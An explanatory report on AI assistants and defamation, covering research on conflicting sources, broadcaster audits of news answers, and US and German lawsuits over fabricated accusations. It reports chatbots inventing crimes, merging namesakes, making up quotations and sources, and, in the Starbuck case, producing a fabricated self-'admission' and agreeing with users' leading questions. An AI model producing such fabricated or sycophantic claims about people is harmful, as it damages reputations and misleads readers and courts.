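An assistant rarely knows how many people share a name or how common a detail is among them. It shouldn't tell the user that the accountant has a 34% chance of being a criminal, because the figure would look like a finding and she might lose the job anyway. The formula also assumes that the page is about a criminal with that name. In Bernklau's case the name and the town matched because he had written the articles.

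### When the sources disagree

Pages about the right person may still contradict one another. Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the pages conflict. They collected 458 questions, with about nine Google results each, and trained annotators sorted the questions by the kind of conflict. The researchers then used an automated judge to rate whether each model had responded suitably. Its ratings matched human ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 100. The percentages below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on.

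| Disagreement | Questions | Suitable response | Standard prompt | Model first identifies the kind | Researchers supply the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answer directly | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false source | 67 | Use the current, reliable answer | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the dispute neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |

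The biggest gain came on disputed questions, where making the model first identify the kind of disagreement doubled its score. Its typical mistake had been to give only one side, or to give both with a strong tilt towards one. Reporting an accusation without the denial is the same mistake. With the extra step, the model did slightly worse when the sources agreed. A common mistake on those questions was to express doubt where there was none. In an answer about a person, this could make a settled criminal conviction sound like an open question.

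Errors from outdated sources were harder to correct. The researchers gave the models publication dates where they had them, but even when they also told Gemini what kind of disagreement the sources contained, it responded suitably only 80% of the time. This matters for someone who was charged with a crime and later acquitted, though the outdated answers in this test concerned facts that don't affect anyone's reputation, such as how many people have visited the International Space Station.

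Good citations didn't guarantee a suitable response. With the standard prompt, the search results supported more than 90% of each model's factual sentences, but the models in the study responded suitably only 59% to 68% of the time.

A model has to notice a disagreement between sources before it can describe it. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) gave five models 1,080 pairs of short texts that contradicted each other, often in ways that become clear only after combining several facts. For example, one article might say that Jana Holt was abroad for all of 2019, while another says she signed false accounts in a London office that March. On average, the models noticed a contradiction in 64.5% of the pairs and correctly located all of it in 40.5%. A model that notices a contradiction but can't locate it can give the user little more than a vague warning.

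A document can also contradict what the model remembers. In *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), Ye, Chen and colleagues gave small models three extra signals. Two measured how well a document fitted the question, in topic and in factual consistency, and the third estimated whether the model could answer without the document. With these signals, the rate at which misleading documents overrode the model's own knowledge was 29 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting.

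They also calculate how much bad documents add to the error rate. If false alarms are rare and a model that has been warned does about as well as it does with good documents, the increase is at most

ρ × α

where ρ is the share of searches that return bad documents and α is the share of those that the detector misses. If one search in five goes wrong and the detector misses a quarter of the bad ones, that means up to five more errors in every 100 answers. This approach suits questions about a senator better than questions about an accountant, because a model has no reliable memory of the accountant to set against a misleading page.

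### Audits of news answers

Experiments like these use deliberately difficult questions, while audits of news answers put more ordinary questions to the products people use. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

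Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the other three is about 18%.

Sourcing aside, 14% of answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?" had significant problems, compared with 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Both men are extremely well documented, so obscurity can't explain the gap. The question about Orbán calls for a judgment, and a good answer has to explain who holds which view and why. In one answer, Gemini said Sweden's public broadcaster was among Orbán's critics, when the broadcaster had only reported the criticism. In another, it put a damaging description of him in quotation marks, although the phrase wasn't in the source.

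The broadcasters also asked whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, which he has denied. When Radio France asked, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence that he had. When a Georgian broadcaster asked, Perplexity found nothing about the incident on one television channel's website and concluded that, according to the channel, Musk had not made the salute. Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as evidence that the accusation was false. An assistant that finds nothing about the accountant could make the same mistake by calling her record clean.

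An attribution can also leave out a source's connections. In an answer about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Similarly, describing an accountant's accuser only as "a former client" leaves out important information if the client is suing her.

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Needless refusals were therefore rare for news questions, many of which were about politicians. The audit is not evidence of how assistants handle questions about private people.

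The audit has some weaknesses. The broadcasters were judging how assistants used their journalism, and they have a stake in the result because they want more control over that use. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems, including Perplexity's reliance on a single channel. Nobody rated human answers to the same questions for comparison.

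The figures are also too old to describe today's assistants. Between the BBC's two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that the organisation was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

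More recent tests are smaller and have different aims, but their results are more encouraging. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of the 30 questions, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked most of the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. People described in such summaries have already sued over them.

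For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as asylum support. Some of the more sensitive questions involved misinformation, and none of the chatbots repeated its core claims. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current and attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Daily repetition can catch problems that a single audit might miss. For example, one check on Bernklau's name during the three quiet days would have suggested that Microsoft had solved the problem.

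Neither test shows how assistants handle a false story about a private person. Journalists and fact-checkers respond to propaganda about a war, so a search can find their corrections. If a blog post falsely accuses an accountant of theft, the post may be the only page on the subject.

### Norms for attaching a crime to a name

The results support checking identity before anything else, because every later precaution fails if the page is about someone else. An assistant should look for details that tie the page to the person the user means, and for any that rule her out. It should also check whether the page names her as the defendant or in another role, such as reporter, lawyer or witness. Researchers have tested whether models can separate people who share a name, but not whether requiring several matching details would reduce false accusations against private people, or how many true warnings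 it would suppress.

The evidence for attribution is stronger. The gain from 36% to 73% on disputed questions shows that changing a model's instructions can make it present a dispute more fairly. But the broadcasters' audit shows that attributions can be false, so the assistant should check that the named source made the claim. Nobody has measured whether readers think less badly of someone when an accusation is attributed to a source.

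An assistant should also date its claims. Readers of "prosecutors charged her in March 2023" can see that the information may be old, whereas "she faces fraud charges" is a claim about the present. Cattan and colleagues and Full Fact both tested whether models give current information, though with questions about general facts and public policy.

To report a person's current legal status, a system that finds a charge should give its date and search again for a verdict or an appeal, since the first search may return only the arrest, which is more widely reported. If it finds no outcome, it should say so without implying that the case is still open. None of these tests measured how often assistants miss an acquittal, although researchers could build such a test from court cases with known outcomes.

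The same goes for reporting a published denial. The closest evidence is the test on conflicting opinions, but its questions were about subjects such as diet and the origin of the hot dog, and none involved an accusation against anyone. Searching for a denial would help people who have publicly answered an accusation. An accountant who has never heard of her namesake's trial won't have published a denial, so she depends much more on the identity check.

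## Court cases in the United States

A lawsuit can allow a handful of answers to be examined far more closely than an audit can, because the person described can demand the company's records and question its employees under oath if the case gets far enough. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counted nine libel claims over AI output in American courts by June 2026. None appears to have ended in an award of damages by December 2026.

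### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these cases are decided on whether the company was at fault. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Ill will is not enough, so an editor who detests a politician can print a story about them without actual malice if the editor believes it. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil suits require.

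Someone can be a public figure on one subject and a private person on others. American courts treat a broadcaster who campaigns for gun rights as a public figure in that debate, because the broadcaster chose to join it and can reply to false claims in front of an audience. But to win a suit over a false claim about their divorce, the broadcaster might have to prove only negligence.

Actual malice has to exist in a human mind. Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) about a suit against Google, stresses that the knowledge must belong to the company, not its AI. Even if researchers found signals inside a model that marked an accusation as unsupported, that wouldn't prove that anyone at the company knew. The plaintiff has to identify the people responsible for the publication and show what they knew.

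Plaintiffs can easily prove that a newspaper published a false accusation, but publication by an AI assistant is hard to prove. People who discover the accusation by asking the assistant about themselves may have a screenshot but be unable to show that anyone else read it.

Proving damages can be just as difficult. Some states presume harm from an accusation of crime, but on matters of public concern the plaintiff must still prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages. If an assistant said that Jana Holt, the accountant with a convicted namesake, was a fraudster, she might prove negligence and still have to show a loss. Her best evidence would be the clients who chose another accountant without telling her, but she wouldn't know who they were.

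### The unsettled reach of Section 230

Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what third parties post, doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create, even in part.

An assistant writes its own sentences, so it seems to fall outside the protection. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer take this view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The counterargument is that the information comes from other people's pages. This is strongest when the assistant copies a passage word for word, and much weaker when it reports a criminal conviction that none of the pages mentions.

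Two rulings from March 2026 give some support to this distinction, although they concern fraudulent advertising on Facebook, not defamation. Investors in *Bouck v. Meta* said they had clicked on advertisements in which well-known business figures promoted an investment. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the investors had adequately alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools. In a companion case, *Suddeth*, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) explains that the *Bouck* investors later lost on securities law grounds. A trial court's preliminary ruling about advertisements doesn't bind a court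 that hears a libel case over an assistant's output.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a syndicated radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it over its politics. Riehl was on the foundation's board and had a copy of the complaint.

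*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes how a journalist asked ChatGPT about a different lawsuit. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read the file. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which said the suit accused Walters of embezzlement as a foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, although the real suit had nothing to do with embezzlement.

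Riehl was unlikely to believe the accusation because he knew what the suit was about and had seen made-up answers from ChatGPT before. He had also read in ChatGPT's replies that its information ended before the foundation filed the complaint. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. She gave three separate reasons.

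One of Cason's reasons was that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer, and pointed to OpenAI's general disclaimers and the specific warnings in the conversation. AEI, a think tank, quotes her finding that ChatGPT had warned Riehl it couldn't open the link and had no information about the relevant period. Riehl also didn't believe the answer.

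Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't be enough. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which his lawyers compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison suits the line about possible mistakes that appears under every answer, but it is less suited to a warning that the model hasn't read the document it is about to summarise. Riehl saw both kinds of warning and knew the subject, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the general disclaimer would have been enough by itself. An employer who asks about an unfamiliar accountant usually gets only that disclaimer. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman observes that if the general disclaimer is enough, this whole category of lawsuit is finished.

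The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI fell short. He argued that it was negligent to release a product that the company knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability and not negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called nobody to contradict this. Cason also considered Walters a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, which is a higher standard than negligence.

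A better-prepared plaintiff might argue this part of the case more effectively. Under Volokh's theory of negligence, for example, a plaintiff could point to a missing precaution, such as a check that quotations are real, and ask why the company didn't use it. But Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. A smaller company could take the same care in proportion to its means and still look negligent by comparison.

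The last reason was that Walters couldn't recover damages. He admitted under questioning that the answer hadn't harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for actual harm, which defeated any presumption that an accusation of crime had harmed him. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to be much of a guide to stronger ones, and this seems right. The only known reader of the accusation disbelieved it, checked it and kept it to himself. Cason's decision shows that a company can defeat a claim like that, but not what would have happened if a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract.

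### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued two AI companies. In April 2025 he sued Meta in Delaware, alleging that its assistant had falsely connected him to the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasted Meta's assistant with older voice assistants such as Alexa, which retrieve fixed answers. Meta settled in August 2025, before any judge had ruled on whether it was at fault, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI.

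Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, for $15 million according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023 in Bard, an earlier chatbot. But the 22 statements for which Starbuck seeks damages all date from August 14 to October 17, 2025.

Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the statements about Starbuck. Nine concern sexual abuse or misconduct and four place him at the Capitol riot. Others give him a criminal record, a fictitious former wife and a guilty plea after a shooting. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made all of this up, along with the news articles it cited, and Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true. As with Turley, many were worded as a careful reporter would word them, only as accusations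 someone had made, but there was no accuser. Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot once called for "extreme caution and sensitivity" before describing an invented allegation in detail.

Notice matters more in Starbuck's case than it did in Walters's. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on or about July 31 and August 12, 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

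Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage no evidence is available, so a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is unusually low, requiring only that success be possible, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion in full but made clear that she wasn't endorsing the truth of any of Starbuck's allegations.

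In this motion, Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice. It didn't raise Section 230, and it assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide whether it can. On damages, she found that Starbuck's account of his distress, including a fear that somebody might attack his family, was enough for the case to continue.

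Google relied heavily on the Walters decision, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and knew which warnings Riehl had received. Adams didn't know what Google's disclaimer had said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen it. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes in general, while Starbuck alleges that Google knew of the falsehoods about him and did nothing.

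The strength of that last point depends on the letters' contents. Adams hadn't seen them, because neither side had given them to the court. She considered it possible that they identified the same 22 claims, reached the people who police the AI's output, and led to no correction even though Google could have made one. Since both letters came before all 22 statements, they could have identified those claims only if Google's systems had already been producing them. A general complaint about defamation would be much weaker evidence of actual malice.

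Google also objected that its lawyers don't engineer its AI. Adams wasn't convinced that the people responsible for policing its output must be engineers, and left the question for later. She also gave some weight to the older posts on X, which were about Bard, because Google had since merged Bard into Gemini, its current assistant, and the two might share a fault.

### The chatbot's "admission"

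Part of the ruling depends on statements Google's AI generated about itself. Starbuck alleges that it admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically.

The figure of 2.8 million people helped his case on publication. He had alleged that his children and colleagues saw false statements and that two strangers had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, but he hadn't named the strangers or said exactly which answers they had read. Adams reasoned that if 2.8 million people had received something false about him, she could infer that some of them had received the statements in the lawsuit. The claim of engineered bias helped his case on actual malice because, if it were true, Google would have acted deliberately.

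Google argued that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the output of a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company also said he had misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Starbuck's lawyer called Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

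Adams declined to throw out the admission. She reasoned that a system that often produces false statements may sometimes produce true ones, and that assuming Starbuck had manipulated it would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour, which a judge can't do on a motion to dismiss. She left open the possibility that the AI tracks its users, counted them correctly and understands its own design. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she had put off the case's first-of-their-kind questions.

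The admission is very weak evidence of what happened. A chatbot writes answers about itself the same way it writes answers about anything else. Its training can't include a count of the people who will later ask about Starbuck. To give a true figure, it would need access to Google's usage records and some way to identify the false answers in them. The exact number makes the claim sound as if it came from such records, just as the date of a newspaper article made the accusation against Turley sound researched.

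The claim about bias has a similar weakness. A model can't work out its developers' motives by inspecting itself. It might have drawn on a document about them, but then the document would be the evidence. Chatbots also tend to accept what a user suggests. When Bernklau, the German court reporter, asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father, it said yes. A user who asks a chatbot why its maker is lying about them may likewise get an answer that accepts the accusation.

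An admission is informative only if the chatbot is more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a company engineered a bias against a critic. If it did, persistent questions will produce a confession 40% of the time, and if it didn't, 30% of the time. A confession then raises the 1% to only about 1.3%:

(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.013

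Both percentages are guesses, but anyone with access to the system could estimate the second by pressing it about people who have no quarrel with the company. They could also ask it in several new conversations how many recipients there were. If the number changed each time, as DeepSeek-V3's answers did when Kalai asked for a birthday, the model would clearly be inventing it. A number that stayed the same would still need checking against Google's records, because models can repeat the same mistake.

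Adams said that the parties could look again at how the admission came about once they had evidence. Until then, an assistant can accurately say that a judge allowed Starbuck's claim to proceed, but it would be false to say that a judge found that Google engineered its AI to defame him. That would be a damaging claim about Google without evidence, and Google is entitled to accuracy too. Walters also got past a motion to dismiss, but he lost 16 months later.

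### Merged people and overstated records

While in prison, James Keene worked for the FBI in exchange for early release, trying to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. The story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Google's system may have confused Keene with the suspected killer, much as Copilot confused Bernklau with the defendants he wrote about.

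Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, gives the most recent account of the case in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene complained to Google several times from May 2025 and says the company privately apologised for an error by its AI. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of Keene's suit go ahead, treating Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice.

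According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, Google made the disclaimer argument here too, claiming that ordinary users wouldn't take an AI Overview as fact because of the warnings attached to it. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a warning had appeared, so he couldn't settle the point at that stage. His decision may be a slightly better sign for plaintiffs than Adams's, since a federal complaint has to be plausible, not merely possible.

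Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, and Google had not responded by the following day. He now alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026. He says that an Overview in June again included the claim that he had received a life sentence, and that later ones described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin.

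The newer statements raise harder questions than the old ones. "Kingpin" is partly a matter of degree, so Google might argue that the gist is true, whereas nobody can defend an invented life sentence for murder as a loose description of a different crime. Google also wouldn't necessarily have learned from Keene's 2025 complaints about the murder claims that "kingpin" was false. His strongest evidence of continued fault is probably the June statement, if he can prove it, because it repeats the error he had already reported.

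*Battle v. Microsoft* is the case closest to Jana Holt's problem. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued in 2023 over a Bing answer that combined his biography with another man's conviction in a terrorism case. The two men had very similar names. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the system merged two unrelated documents. Each may have been accurate, but combining them produced a false statement. The case could have been the most useful American one on how careful an assistant should be before treating two people as one. But a federal judge in Maryland sent it to arbitration in 2024, and no outcome appears to be public.

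Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over statements in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a suit. A company may find it easier than a private person to prove a loss, since it can produce cancelled orders, but four of Wolf River's officers, whom some Overviews had named, are also plaintiffs. Google moved the case to federal court, where a judge held that Google had missed a deadline and sent the case back to state court. As of mid-November 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's running list of posts on these cases included no later developments in the case. Two Munich publishers have brought a comparable case in Germany (ASIS International, 2026).

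Sergii Grybniak has sued Google and X, alleging that Google's AI and Grok both produced false statements that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or misrepresentation, and continued to do so after he told the companies about the mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had accused him of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering the offering. A court ruled against him on registration but found that the facts on fraud were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to a $100,000 penalty.

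Volokh examined a sample of Grok's output and thought that the part attributing the accusation to the SEC seemed quite true, but that the words "and a federal court ruling" seemed wrong. The sentence had a real source and the right person, and would have been fair without those words. Libel suits over newspaper stories often involve this kind of overstatement, so courts have more experience with it than with fabrications such as a nonexistent wife. They may ask whether readers would think much less of a man whom a court had found liable for fraud than of one who settled a fraud accusation, and many readers probably would.

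| Case | Alleged falsehood | Latest public status found |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | He had a near-namesake's conviction | Sent to arbitration, 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | The attorney general had sued the company | Back in Minnesota state court |
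| Starbuck v. Google | 22 statements, many about sexual abuse or crime | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | He was serving life for murder | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | A court had found him responsible for fraud | Filed by June 2026 |

### What the evidence in a lawsuit can establish

If Starbuck's case against Google reaches the stage of exchanging evidence, his lawyers could obtain the letters to the legal department, find out who read them, and ask what those people did. Google may have records of the prompts that produced the 22 statements, which would help show whether Starbuck led the chatbot towards them. The two strangers could testify about what they read, although Starbuck's lawyer conceded in court that identifying them may be a problem.

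Usage records could even show how often an assistant makes false accusations about one person. If 10,000 people had asked Google's AI about Starbuck and 2,000 had received a false accusation against him, the rate for him would be 20%. But that rate would be a poor guide to the rate for anyone else, because people whom assistants always describe accurately have no reason to sue. Starbuck is also a prominent political activist who noticed the problem, complained repeatedly and found lawyers.

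The small number of lawsuits also does not show that false accusations are rare. To sue, a private person has to discover the answer, find someone else who read it, and pay a lawyer, usually without knowing how much the answer has harmed them. Some who do sue will settle or go to arbitration, and then the public may never see the evidence. To estimate how often assistants falsely accuse people, researchers would need to ask the assistants about a large sample of people, most of whom have never complained.

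## Court cases in Germany and other countries

American plaintiffs have struggled to show that anyone believed a false answer and acted on it. A Canadian musician lost a concert because of a false answer and sued, but he later withdrew the lawsuit. German courts have ordered Google and xAI to stop making particular false statements. The order against xAI came within seven weeks of the statement's appearance.

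### A publisher mistaken for a scam

Munich Regional Court I issued the more detailed German ruling. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated May 28, 2026, and *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) gives the same date. However, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on June 12 that the court had ruled that day. The plaintiffs were a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

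On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the Overview, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to be harder to identify. The Overview also advised readers to send objections by registered post and consult a lawyer. A search six days later produced a similar answer, which also mentioned unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages.

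Google's system had mixed in information about other businesses, one of which had a similar name. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another company and didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other businesses. The accountant's case involved the same problem, but with people instead of companies.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They used the form, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the system could evidently distinguish the two.

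### Why the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who infringes another's rights directly and someone who contributes to an infringement by others. Search engines have usually belonged in the second group. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, and has to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation. It reasoned that people can't use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that search engines have no contact with the people who write the pages they list.

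The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating the Overview differently from ordinary search results. It answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used, and told readers what to do. Above all, it contained claims that the linked pages didn't make. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Google could have compared the Overview with the linked pages without contacting the people who wrote them. People can find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, so the argument that had protected ordinary results didn't apply.

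The judges also thought that under the lighter rule, which would require Google to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because it had never made the accusation. Vetrugno considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

The court left open whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins only when it receives notice, because the publishers had given notice twice. If later courts adopt that rule, people who never learn what appears about them in an Overview will get less protection from the Munich decision than its headlines suggest.

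It is also unclear how courts will treat an Overview that accurately summarises a false page. Google pointed to real customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The judges replied that Google had made these complaints its own by rewriting them, and that reviews by unknown users didn't show the complaints were true. This reasoning is broad, because all summaries rewrite their sources. A user deciding whether to subscribe has good reason to want to know about the reviews. An answer such as "several reviewers say they paid and received nothing" would have been more accurate, though the ruling doesn't establish that attribution would have protected Google.

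### Source links, warnings and opinions

Google argued that the links showed readers that the information came from other websites, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check the links but held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse making it. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers, whose front pages many people read without opening the paper. The judges added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is a fair reply, since Google promotes Overviews as a way to save time.

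Warnings counted for much more in Walters v. OpenAI, where Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the document. The Munich court found nothing in the Overview to suggest that its content might be unreliable, so the decision doesn't settle what effect a prominent, specific warning such as "these pages may describe another company" would have.

Google also lost on the claims the court classed as opinion. A statement that a firm is "known for" dubious practices mixes fact and judgment, and German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. The court still banned this statement because it rested on a false claim that the firm was connected with the other businesses. It also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human critic's, because an algorithm had produced the opinion rather than a person at Google. Volokh would protect AI output more strongly.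 Users have their own interest in receiving such judgments, whether or not anyone at the company holds them, and the court might have given that interest more attention.

The court rejected some of the publishers' objections, including one to a claim that they worked with a debt collection firm. The judges didn't think this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection, because it regarded this as at most a conclusion readers might draw. This reasoning is a little surprising, since the first Overview ended by describing a "known scheme" in nearly those words.

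### The order, the possible fine and the appeal

The court issued an interim injunction, an order that applies before any full trial. Each future breach can cost Google up to €250,000 or lead to the detention of its managers for up to six months. The publishers received no damages because they had asked only for an order to stop. Google must pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher 10%.

The disputed text no longer appeared by the time of the ruling. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and its algorithms might produce the claims again. The court also declined to limit the order to Germany, relying on EU rules under which member states recognise one another's judgments. Those rules don't make the order enforceable in California, for example.

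The judges relied partly on a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other businesses. In German interim proceedings, a party only has to make its facts credible, a lower standard than full proof. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on June 15 that Google was set to appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to be public as of December 2026, so other courts may still interpret the law differently.

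The plaintiffs were companies, so they relied on their right to protect their commercial reputation. The court didn't apply EU data protection law, which covers only natural persons. An accountant could rely on both her right to protect her reputation and data protection law, and her personal reputation would probably receive at least as much protection as a publisher's.

### The Hamburg order against xAI

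A Hamburg court had already held xAI responsible for a post by its assistant Grok. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied publicly to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Grok included the campaigning association Campact, claiming that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. The court issued its order, LG Hamburg (2025), on September 23 without an oral hearing. The order also carries fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

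xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges held that AI authorship was no excuse, because xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. They noted that Grok describes its own answers as based on facts, so users may give them particular weight. A company that advertises accuracy will find it harder to argue later that nobody should have believed its assistant.

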